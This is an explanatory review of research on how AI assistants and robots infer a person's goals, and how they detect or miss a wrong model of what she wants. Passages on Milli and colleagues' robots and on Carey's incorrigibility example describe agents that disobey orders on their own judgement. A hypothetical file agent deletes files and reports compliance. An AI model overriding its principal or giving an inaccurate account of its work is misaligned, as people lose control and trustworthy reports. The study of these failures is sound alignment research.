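With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Sixteen real people then built a house with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it had made the walls too tall and the person broke one of the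 extra blocks, it removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of human behaviour for training the assistant. The two that assumed people act rationally, or rationally with some random error, predicted real players' actions badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that combined planning with imitation of real players gave the best results, using only 18 recorded sessions with five people.

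Such assistants also face a theoretical limit on how well they can learn in general. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied games in which a human and an assistant interact repeatedly and only the human sees the state of the world. They gave the first efficient learning methods that guarantee the pair will approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

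### The cost of committing too early

An assistant may have to undo its work if it acts on its first guess about a goal, but it will be too late to help if it waits until it is certain. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to consider several possible goals at once. They trained small language models to infer possible goals from someone's actions and assign each a probability, without giving the models the true goals. The training rewarded lists that made the observed actions likely and contained plausible goals, with a bonus for spreading probability over several goals.

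The researchers tested the models in a simulated apartment, where a helper watches someone do a chore, such as setting the table, and then joins in. They measured speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. At a speedup of 19%, a chore that takes 119 steps alone takes 100 with help.

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.3% |
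| MindZero | 19.1% |
| MindZero, without checking that goals are plausible | 17.0% |
| MindZero, with only one goal at a time | 10.3% |
| MindZero, without the bonus for spreading probability | 5.2% |

Allowing only one guess cut the benefit nearly in half. Removing the bonus cut it even more, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model becoming overconfident in a single goal too early. Listing alternatives seems to help little if the agent gives them almost no weight.

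An agent that changes its guess too readily does no better. In a simpler grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash changed their guesses so often that the helper kept turning around, never picked anything up, and provided no speedup.

In a study with 12 students, MindZero gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training. Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4%, but the study was too small to show a real difference between it and MindZero.

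In conversation too, an assistant can hold its hypotheses as text. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It can drop candidates and add new ones as the user says more, so the set of goals doesn't have to be fixed in advance. On household planning tasks with simulated users, the system satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions. Some of that gain comes from how the system decides when to ask.

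### What the inference takes for granted

All these methods rely on the agent being able to consider the true goal and having a correct model of the human. MindZero's instructions for the apartment name five types of chore, so MindZero has no good description of someone packing for a holiday. Alice's robot has a similar problem if it sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue and considers only reward functions that are weighted sums of these amounts. Probably none of those functions would match what she wants.

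An assistant with a wrong model of the human can be worse than no assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes simulated people who choose repeatedly between options while still learning which ones they like. Assistance helped most of them when the assistant's model accounted for this learning. When the model instead assumed that they already knew what they liked and made occasional mistakes, some did worse than they would have alone.

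The agent's 72% confidence in fiscal quarters depends on the same two assumptions. If the manager opened the February-to-April file because a colleague had asked about April's sales, she would have been equally likely to open it whichever quarters she wanted, and the probability should have stayed at 30%. If she wants a table of the past twelve months, the agent has only moved probability from one wrong answer to another.

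## Noticing that none of the goals considered fits the evidence

The manager has now read the bank's email and wants a table of the past twelve months. The agent is 72% sure she wants her third fiscal quarter and 28% sure she wants the third calendar quarter, so it sends her a draft that starts in August. She replies, "It should start last November."

This reply would be odd under either goal. The agent gives it a probability of 0.03 if she wants the fiscal quarter, since she might like last year's figures for comparison, and 0.02 if she wants the calendar quarter. It then updates as usual.

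| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal quarter | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.0216 | 0.79 |
| Calendar quarter | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.0056 | 0.21 |

The agent is now more confident in fiscal quarters, although they don't explain her reply. If she sent ten messages that fitted this badly, and the agent treated them as independent, it would end up more than 99% sure of fiscal quarters. The two products add up to 0.0272, the probability the agent would have given her reply before it arrived. This low number is the sign of trouble, but the agent only divides by it and then discards it.

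Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior of a wrong model ends up on a limited set of hypotheses, and that it may never settle on one of them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, in a broad class of models, the posterior gathers around the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth would. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give an approximate formula:

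P(goal, after n observations) ∝ prior × exp(−n × (d − d*))

Here d is the goal's divergence from the truth, and d* is the smallest divergence of any goal on the list. The posterior depends only on the difference between them, so it looks the same whether the best goal on the list is nearly right or badly wrong. If two goals tie for the smallest divergence, the agent can keep switching between them forever, confident in each one in turn.

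### Checking the model as well as the goals

Gelman and Shalizi call this the "Bayesian principal–agent problem". The agent is software that can only shift probability among a fixed list of hypotheses, and the principal is the scientist who uses it and knows the list is incomplete.

Adding "something else" to the list isn't enough, because the agent has no good way to decide how probable the manager's reply would be if she wanted something it hasn't thought of. Suppose "something else" starts at 5%. If the agent gives her reply a likelihood of 0.01 under it, the posterior is 2%. If it chooses 0.5, the posterior is 49%.

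Gelman and Shalizi recommend a separate check, in which the scientist simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. They used such checks in a study of how income affects voting in American states. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others, but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted its predictions against the survey data, the two didn't match. They then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did this without calculating the probability that any of their models was true.

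The comparison with simulated data is necessary because a low likelihood means little by itself. Almost any exact sentence the manager might type is improbable, so the agent must check whether it is improbable compared with what she would normally type if she had the goal in question. Suppose the agent expects someone who wants fiscal quarters to approve the draft with probability 0.60, ask for a change of format with probability 0.25, query a figure with probability 0.12, and ask for a table starting last November with probability 0.03. The chance of a reply at least as unusual as hers is then only 3%. But if the agent had expected any one of 40 small requests, each with probability 0.025, any of those requests would be ordinary.

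A check like this can reject a model even when nobody has a better one. Gelman and Shalizi see this as an advantage, noting that physicists knew Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, replies that the result depends on which feature of the data one tests. He generated data from a curve, fitted a straight line, and devised a measure of how much the data bent away from it. If the line had been right, a bend at least that large would have appeared about 12% of the time, too often to reject the line by the usual standards. Yet the bend was easy to see on a graph, and fitting a model with a curvature term showed it clearly. He recommends treating a failed check as a reason to build a larger model.

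An agent that has to decide whether to stop work needs only the rejection. To start again, it needs the larger model.

### Estimating confidence along with the goal

Robotics researchers built a check of this kind into goal inference. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, start from the formula for noisily rational choice and infer its rationality parameter, β, together with the goal instead of fixing it in advance. They treat β as a measure of how well that goal explains what the person did, and call this measure situational confidence.

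Suppose the manager can reply to a fiscal draft in three ways, and that only the reply that fits her goal is worth anything to her (a reward of 1 against 0). If she wants fiscal quarters, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Reply | β = 3 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the draft | 91% | 33% |
| Asks for calendar quarters | 4.5% | 33% |
| Asks for a table starting last November | 4.5% | 33% |

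If she wants calendar quarters, the first two rows swap and the last stays the same. So when she asks for a table starting last November, her reply is about seven times as likely at β = 0, where she chooses at random, as at β = 3, under either goal. An agent that began by giving the two values of β equal probability would now be 88% sure of β = 0, whichever goal it considered. The agent can't learn from her reply which quarters she wants, but the reply strongly suggests that neither goal on its list is right.

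The full method works as follows:

1. The robot calculates how probable the person's action would be for every combination of a goal, θ, and a value of β.
2. It updates its probability for each combination as usual: new b(θ, β) ∝ P(action, given θ and β) × old b(θ, β).
3. For each goal, it finds the most probable β.
4. If that value is below a threshold for every goal, it concludes that none of its goals explains the action.

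Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses. A robot working jointly with someone can stop and ask. A robot doing its own task near a person can discard the input and continue. Or the robot can give an input less weight the more poorly its candidate goals explain it. Discarding input seems the riskiest, because the corrections a robot can't explain include those about dangers nobody told it to consider.

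An experiment tested the idea on a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 goals, each a different weighting of three criteria: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Twelve people demonstrated what they wanted by guiding the arm by hand. When they avoided the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the robot's criteria, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 19 goals and concentrated it at the lowest values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations strengthened this result, whereas with a fixed β, more evidence can increase a robot's confidence in a wrong goal.

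People also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves, and then it has to react almost at once. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe someone who pushes the arm away from her body. The push also happens to move the cup a little closer to the table. A robot that knows about the table but not about bodies will conclude that she wants the cup lower. Yet someone who wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down, with less effort. The robot can therefore compare her push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about:

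confidence = k ÷ (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and λ is how much the robot assumes she minds the effort. If she pushed with a strength of 5 where 1 would have been enough, the difference between the squares is 24. If she pushed with a strength of 1.1, the difference is only 0.21, and the robot's confidence is more than 100 times higher. The robot then changes its goal in proportion to the probability that it has understood the push. Bobu and colleagues used recorded pushes from 12 people whose aims they knew to convert confidence into that probability.

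In the later user study, another 12 people corrected a moving robot arm that carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle. When one of the robot's concerns matched the correction, estimating confidence made no significant difference. When none did, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001), and its goal shifted less (p = 0.0025).

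Participants agreed that it made fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate it significantly better at understanding what they wanted or at completing the task. This is to be expected, because a robot that doesn't represent a cup's angle can't learn to keep the cup upright. It can only avoid learning something false instead.

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to robots that help a person steer. In one test, the robot arm moved directly towards a target the robot didn't know about. The robot knew of two other targets, and its probability for one of them soon rose to 1 because that target fitted the movement less badly than the other. But its confidence, which it estimated separately for each target, stayed so low for both that it would have left the person in full control.

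Eleven people then steered a simulated robot arm from a keyboard. When the target or task was new to the robot, an older method pulled the arm towards a wrong target, and users had to counteract it. The version that estimated its confidence led to smaller errors and less effort than the older method, and did about as well as no help. A robot can do better only by learning the new goal, which this one later did from five demonstrations.

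### Obeying first, then testing the model

If a robot suspects that its list of goals is incomplete, it could simply do as it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the drawbacks of doing so. In the paper's model, a person gives a series of orders, and for each one the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer.

People sometimes give orders that are bad for them. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of a person's goal, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the person ever makes mistakes. It can do better only by disobeying some orders, and in the long run it follows only those that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

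The result depends on the robot knowing what the person might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues described each action by a set of features and the person's goal by a weight for each feature. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones was more obedient than one with the correct model, and eventually gained the full advantage over a robot that always obeyed. A robot that lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

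A robot can sometimes tell that its model of a person's goals is missing a feature she cares about, because her order makes no sense under any goal the robot can represent. Suppose a self-driving car assumes that its owner cares only about speed, and that it can drive slowly, moderately or fast. If she likes speed, driving fast is best, and if she dislikes it, driving slowly is best. A moderate pace is never the best choice, however strongly she likes or dislikes speed. If she orders a moderate pace anyway, she either made a mistake or cares about something else, such as fuel.

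Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for robots that use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Their theorem covers a robot that has seen a single order and can consider large enough weights. The robot will follow the order if some set of weights makes it the best option, and otherwise it won't. If such weights exist, scaling them all up moves the order's probability toward 1, while weights that make some other action better can never raise it above one half. The robot will therefore choose weights that make the order best.

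The robot uses the theorem like this:

1. It obeys every order during a trial period.
2. It takes each of those orders alone, ignoring the rest, and finds the weights that fit it best. It then checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action with those weights.
3. If nearly all the orders pass, it starts acting on its estimate from all of them together. If not, it goes on obeying.

The robot has to take the orders one at a time. Once it has learned from several, it will disagree with some of them even if its model is right, because people make mistakes.

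In the simulations, the person chose among ten actions with ten random features, and β was 0.5 in the notation used here. The trial lasted ten orders. The test increased what a robot earned if it lacked features and made no difference if it lacked none.

The theorem also implies that the test will miss small gaps. If a robot can see only one of the ten features, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, and many orders will therefore fail the test. But with nine features, each of the ten actions is still best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacked one feature would pass the test and start to disobey.

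### How language models handle evidence that doesn't fit

The robots in these experiments had short lists of goals or a few numerical features. A language model can describe almost any goal, so it is more likely to be able to express the true one. It still has to notice when the goal it was given doesn't explain what the person is doing.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested this with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or directing a planetary rover. In each puzzle, a person wants several things but tells the robot only some of them. The model sees the stated goals and the plan the person expects the robot to follow, which aims at both the stated and unstated goals. It also sees that the person is mistaken about the starting situation. Its task is to list everything the person wants.

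Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, found 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle, and named exactly the right goals in 15% to 56% of cases. Gemma-4-26B did worse, finding 30% to 49% of the goals and naming exactly the right ones in 8% to 32% of cases. Neither asked a question unprompted, but the prompt told them to give an answer, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave in a conversation.

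When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions, most of Qwen's were about mismatches between the plan and the stated goals, so it could find the discrepancy when told to look for one. Another language model, which knew the true goals, answered as the person, sometimes wrongly. Gemma's share of fully correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's on the rover puzzles fell from 52% to 37%. A model can notice the misfit and still get the goal wrong by inventing a goal for every unexplained step. Both models became more likely to add goals the person didn't have. Gemma did this in 33% of its answers, up from 17%, and Qwen in 36%, up from 11%.

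Models may also respond to repeated errors by becoming less consistent, without changing how they interpret the person. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions from two speakers. One expected them to fill gaps from context, and the other, called Literal Lisa, did not. The models often got Lisa's incomplete instructions wrong. They kept favouring whatever was plausible in context but began to mix in what the paper calls "noisy" actions. They rated themselves less certain about her incomplete instructions than about the other speaker's, so they had some sense that their interpretation was failing.

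An agent built on a language model could run a rough version of Gelman and Shalizi's check. Before sending the manager a draft, it would write down the replies it expects if its interpretation is right. It would then compare her actual reply with them. If it waited until she replied to decide what it had expected, it could make almost any reply fit its interpretation. For example, it could read "It should start last November" as a request for the fiscal quarter with a year of background.

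### Telling noise from a missing goal

A person whose goal the robot hasn't considered can look just like a person who is bad at showing what she wants. Zurek and colleagues note that a very clumsy operator heading for a known target might seem to be doing something new. The robot would then withdraw its help, even though clumsy operators need it most.

A false alarm can also come from a wrong model of how people behave. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 participants to keep a cup close to the table, which was among the goals the robot considered. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path by that measure dropped straight to the table and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead. A single demonstration often left the robot unsure what the person wanted, though all 12 together pointed to the right goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge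 that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong assumption about human behaviour.

Language models can raise false alarms too. In one case, the 2026 study *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* gave a model 21 possible goals and a series of actions that broke the rules of the puzzle. The model treated the actions as uninformative and all 21 goals as equally likely. Another model found the right goal despite a similar violation.

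The opposite mistake is to treat evidence of a missing goal as noise. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. The more goals a robot can represent, the more likely it is that one of them will fit any single action fairly well, especially if the true goal overlaps with one the robot knows. The robot then needs many varied observations to detect that no single goal fits them all. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features, because those features also make it harder to notice that another one is missing.

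The threshold for raising an alarm involves a similar choice. If an agent stopped whenever a reply had less than a 5% chance under its current interpretation, it would stop on up to one reply in 20 even when it was right. A lower threshold would let more real errors through. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting theirs with a few simulated examples. For physical corrections, they needed recordings of people whose aims they already knew, which an agent with a new principal doesn't have.

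The agent can at least look for a pattern in the requests that don't fit. Gelman and Shalizi observe that people who build statistical models usually assume the errors have no pattern, so a pattern is a sign that the model is missing something. If the manager asks for November, then for the total since last winter, then for a comparison with the spring, all three requests reach further back than the quarter, and she is unlikely to have mistyped every one. But a habit would also produce a pattern. If she always dates her files by the month in which she closes the accounts, her requests will be off by a month every time, and the agent could mistake that habit for a new goal.

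## Misreadings that the evidence cannot reveal

An agent can notice that it has misread its principal only if the principal does something it didn't expect. Suppose a manager asks in early November for "the quarter's revenue", meaning the latest three complete months, and the agent thinks she means the third fiscal quarter. Both periods run from August to October, so she approves the agent's table, and the agent becomes more confident in its reading even though her request and approval fit both. When she asks again in early December, she wants September to November, but the agent sends her August to October.

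### When two goals lead to the same behaviour

Bobu and colleagues ran into this problem with their robot arm, which took account of a laptop on the table but not of distance from a person. When people first guided the cup away from their own bodies, the robot rightly had low situational confidence in every goal. The researchers then repeated the task with the person starting from a different position. Some people now kept the cup well away from the laptop as well as from themselves, and from one such demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

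Other people moved the cup along the shortest path that avoided their bodies, ignoring the laptop. That path didn't fit the goal of protecting the laptop or any other goal the robot considered, so its confidence stayed low. The robot reasoned the same way in both cases, but it could detect its error only when the person happened to take a path that fit one goal but not the other.

When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the laptop goal came out as slightly more likely, but with less confidence than when people really were protecting the laptop. A robot that learns from one person may not get such a mixture. If she always takes the wide path, each demonstration will probably increase its confidence in the wrong goal. The mistake does no harm while the laptop stays put, because avoiding the laptop also keeps the coffee away from her, but if someone moves the laptop, the robot may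 carry the cup right past her.

### When the agent confuses two actions

More varied behaviour would have helped Bobu's robot, but it would not help the agent in a thought experiment from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017). In the experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two actions and always picks the better one. The agent's model of the world treats the two as a single action, and whenever the agent performs that action, it does the worse version.

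Carey gives this agent the trial-period test that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys at first and checks whether its model accounts for the person's orders. The agent predicts the person's choice correctly every time, so it passes. Once it starts acting on its own judgement, it always takes the worse action. If the better action earns 1 point and the worse one loses 1, the agent earns 10 points in a ten-step trial and loses them all in the next ten steps. Its losses then grow without limit.

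The manager's agent could fail in the same way. At the end of each month she clears a folder by moving its files to an archive. The agent's log records "cleared folder" whether files are moved or deleted, so the agent correctly predicts that she will clear the folder every month. When it takes over the job, it deletes the files. Watching her for another year would not have helped, because the log would still not have shown which of the two she was doing. She could discover the mistake by opening the archive.

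### When the agent is wrong about the person's options

An agent may also identify a person's choice correctly but be wrong about which options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She doesn't notice that the shop also sells a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

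Suppose the robot starts out thinking she is equally likely to care about packaging or value. It expects a shopper who cares about packaging to buy the flashy packet with probability 0.9, and one who cares about value to buy it with probability 0.1. After her purchase, it is 90% sure that she cares about packaging. It should still be at 50%, because she noticed only that packet and would have bought it whichever she cared about. The next week she buys the same packet, just as the robot predicted, and it becomes 99% sure that she cares about packaging.

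If a person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list of her options, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied errors that the robot can't detect this way. In their simulations, a person demonstrated the best path available to her across a grid containing lava, and the robot had a mistaken list of the paths she could have taken. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew her real options. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

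| Was the best path open to the person? | Robot's list, compared with her real options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

A negative figure means the robot did better with the wrong list than it would have with the right one. The first two rows are equal and opposite because the person picks the same path from either list, so swapping the lists turns a loss into a gain. The median regret was zero in every row. A few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7, raised the average in the last row.

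In one example of this worst type, the simulated person had only bad paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted to spend as long as possible walking through lava, the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options, which makes this worst case less likely. But the peanut robot went wrong by assuming one option too many. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean "end". The robot assumed she had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That extra option led to a regret of 0.666.

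### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

All these agents had a particular fact wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an agent with no such errors would still be unable to work out what someone wants from behaviour alone. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What a person does depends on her goal and on her decision procedure, which turns the goal into actions. The decision procedure includes all her skills, biases and mistakes.
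2. Observation shows only what she does. Even if the agent knew what she would do in every possible situation, it would know only the combined result of the two.
3. Every possible goal fits that behaviour if the agent pairs it with a suitable decision procedure. One such procedure ignores the goal and produces the behaviour anyway.
4. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be.
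5. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complicated than these.

Suppose the manager objects whenever she gets a draft with calendar quarters, and that objecting gets her a table with fiscal quarters. At least three pairs predict this perfectly:

| Pair | Value to her of objecting | Value to her of accepting | How she decides | Table that would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goal R | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest value | Fiscal |
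| Anti-rational, with goal minus R | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest value | Calendar |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Always objects, whatever the values | Either |

The fourth premise is surprising because scientists routinely prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. If the shortest program that reproduces all of the manager's behaviour has 1,000 lines, then any goal and decision procedure that fit her can't together be much shorter, because they also reproduce her behaviour. The indifferent pair needs only those 1,000 lines and a goal that gives everything a value of zero.

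A rational pair can be almost as short. Its goal assigns 1 to whatever the manager would do and 0 to everything else, and its decision procedure picks the option with the highest number. This makes her flawless by definition, because even her typing errors count as what she wanted. The anti-rational pair needs only two more minus signs, one to make the goal's numbers negative and one to make the decision procedure pick the lowest number.

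A reasonable account of a principal's behavior would have to separate her preferences from her mistakes, which takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To infer what someone really thinks chocolate is worth, an agent would need to know how much the number affected her bid.

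Armstrong and Mindermann call the fifth premise a conjecture and support it with informal arguments like this one, but their case doesn't depend entirely on it. Even if an agent found the reasonable pair, it could reverse the sign of the goal and make the decision procedure pick the worst option instead of the best. The new pair would have the opposite goal but predict the same behaviour and be about as simple.

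The length of a program also depends on the programming language, but someone would need to know which pair was right to invent a language in which that pair is very short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem either.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an agent can't learn them from observation alone.

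### How accurate the assumptions need to be

Most methods for inferring goals already assume that people are noisily rational. This assumption excludes the anti-rational and indifferent pairs, but it is only roughly true. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when a model of human behaviour is slightly wrong.

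One of their examples concerns the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. To put numbers on it, suppose a woman can go straight to work or stop at a café first. Stopping is worth 1 to her and nothing else matters, so she stops. Her discount factor is 0.91, but the agent assumes 0.90. The agent might then infer that reaching the café is worth 181 to her, and that going on from there to work is worth −200. With its own discount factor, this explains her behaviour:

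value of stopping = 181 − 0.90 × 200 = 1

With hers, the same rewards give:

value of stopping = 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1

If the agent later learned her true discount factor and planned with these rewards, it would take her straight to work, even though its original model had fit every trip she made.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions score about 0.5. They prove that if an agent's assumed discount factor or its model of what each action leads to is even slightly wrong, the agent can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. These results cover the standard models of human behaviour, including the noisily rational one.

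If the agent knows the person's behaviour completely, an error in the rationality parameter, β, does no such harm, because it only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant and leaves their order unchanged. With little evidence, a β that is too high can still lead the agent to the wrong conclusion, as it did when the manager missed one reply.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the points the agent observes. For better-behaved cases they prove a limit:

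average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when the evidence points more sharply to one reward. The limit requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to choose vanilla.

Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people who flew a simulated lunar lander. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An agent that assumed near-perfect flying therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the agent's model of the pilots more realistic, its estimate of the landing spot steadily improved.

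In this test the agent had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the evidence best, which is rarely true in practice. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, and they warn that relying on the limit there could produce a catastrophic error without anyone knowing.

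But Skalse and Abate's results describe the worst case, in which one bad reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest that limiting the reward functions an agent considers might help. Excluding extreme values like 181 and −200 seems sensible for a trip to a café, as long as this doesn't exclude the true goal. An agent can't tell from either result whether its model of a particular person is good enough.

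### What outside assumptions can supply

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a few assumptions about people, combined with enough data, might be sufficient to infer their goals. Better assumptions seem to help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of human biases reduced the error in the inferred reward.

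Learning the biases from data is harder. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, according to Hong and colleagues.

A language model has probably learned many of people's shared assumptions from their writing, which would explain why it doesn't seriously consider that a manager who objects to calendar quarters secretly wants them. It would also have learned their disagreements. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

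Even good assumptions about people in general aren't enough for an agent to determine what one shopper noticed on the shelf, or to distinguish two actions that a log records as one.

### What varied situations can separate

New situations would expose several of these errors. In the manager's December request, "the fiscal quarter" and "the latest three months" refer to different periods, and once the laptop is moved, protecting it and protecting a person require different actions. If someone put both packets of peanuts in front of the shopper, her next choice would be evidence about whether the packaging matters to her. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that observations from several environments can narrow down the possible reward functions.

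Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, a poker player who calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win his money and think her hand is probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confident play as a sign that he can't be beaten. An observer could tell these goals apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she acts to get what she wants. If she always did whatever was least likely to get her what she wants, she could want to lose and still call with every winning hand.

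That is why a greater variety of situations doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which assumes the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation. It doesn't help Carey's agent either, because the agent would still confuse the better action with the worse one in each new situation.

### Why speech also needs interpreting

The manager can tell the agent, "I want fiscal quarters," but her words are evidence that she does only if the agent assumes that people usually say what they mean. To the agent, speaking is another action that she chooses. If she were anti-rational and wanted calendar quarters, she would say the same thing, because it would get her the wrong table.

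This assumption is much safer than most assumptions about behaviour, and an agent should make it in ordinary work. But people are less reliable when they describe their own reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. In one study, some participants changed their minds about a puzzle involving choices after researchers argued that one answer was rational. An agent that asks someone which of her choices were mistakes may therefore get a different answer on another day.

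Speech also has to address the error in the agent's model, in terms the agent can represent. "I'm keeping the coffee off my shirt" would correct a robot that can represent distance from a person, but a robot without that concept can't use the sentence. The shopper could clear up the peanut mistake by saying that she never saw the cheaper packet, but she won't think to mention a packet she didn't notice, so the robot would have to ask about it.

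If a manager tells her agent, "Archive the files, don't delete them", and the agent interprets both verbs as "clear folder", the instruction will seem to contradict itself, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. If she just says "Archive the files", the agent will agree, delete them, and report that it has done as she asked.

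## Whether a language model can find the error by examining itself

An agent can review its work before handing it over. Suppose a manager wants her third-quarter report to cover August to October, but the agent has built it for July to September. When the agent checks its table, it confirms that the sums and the currency are correct, and it also accepts the months because they match its own reading of her request.

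### The circularity argument

In general terms, the problem is this:

1. To check its work, an agent has to compare the work with a standard.
2. When the question is whether the work is what the principal wanted, the agent's standard is its reading of her goal.
3. The agent followed the same reading when it did the work.
4. The check can therefore catch slips, such as a wrong sum, but it will approve anything that agrees with the reading, even if the reading is wrong.

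Checking the reading itself doesn't help if the agent has nothing else to check it against.

The argument depends on step 2, and a language model usually has more than one standard available. It can reread the manager's exact words and check her company's files. It has learned in training that many companies don't start their accounting year in January. It can also consult a second model. The agent can discover a misreading if the misreading conflicts with any of these sources.

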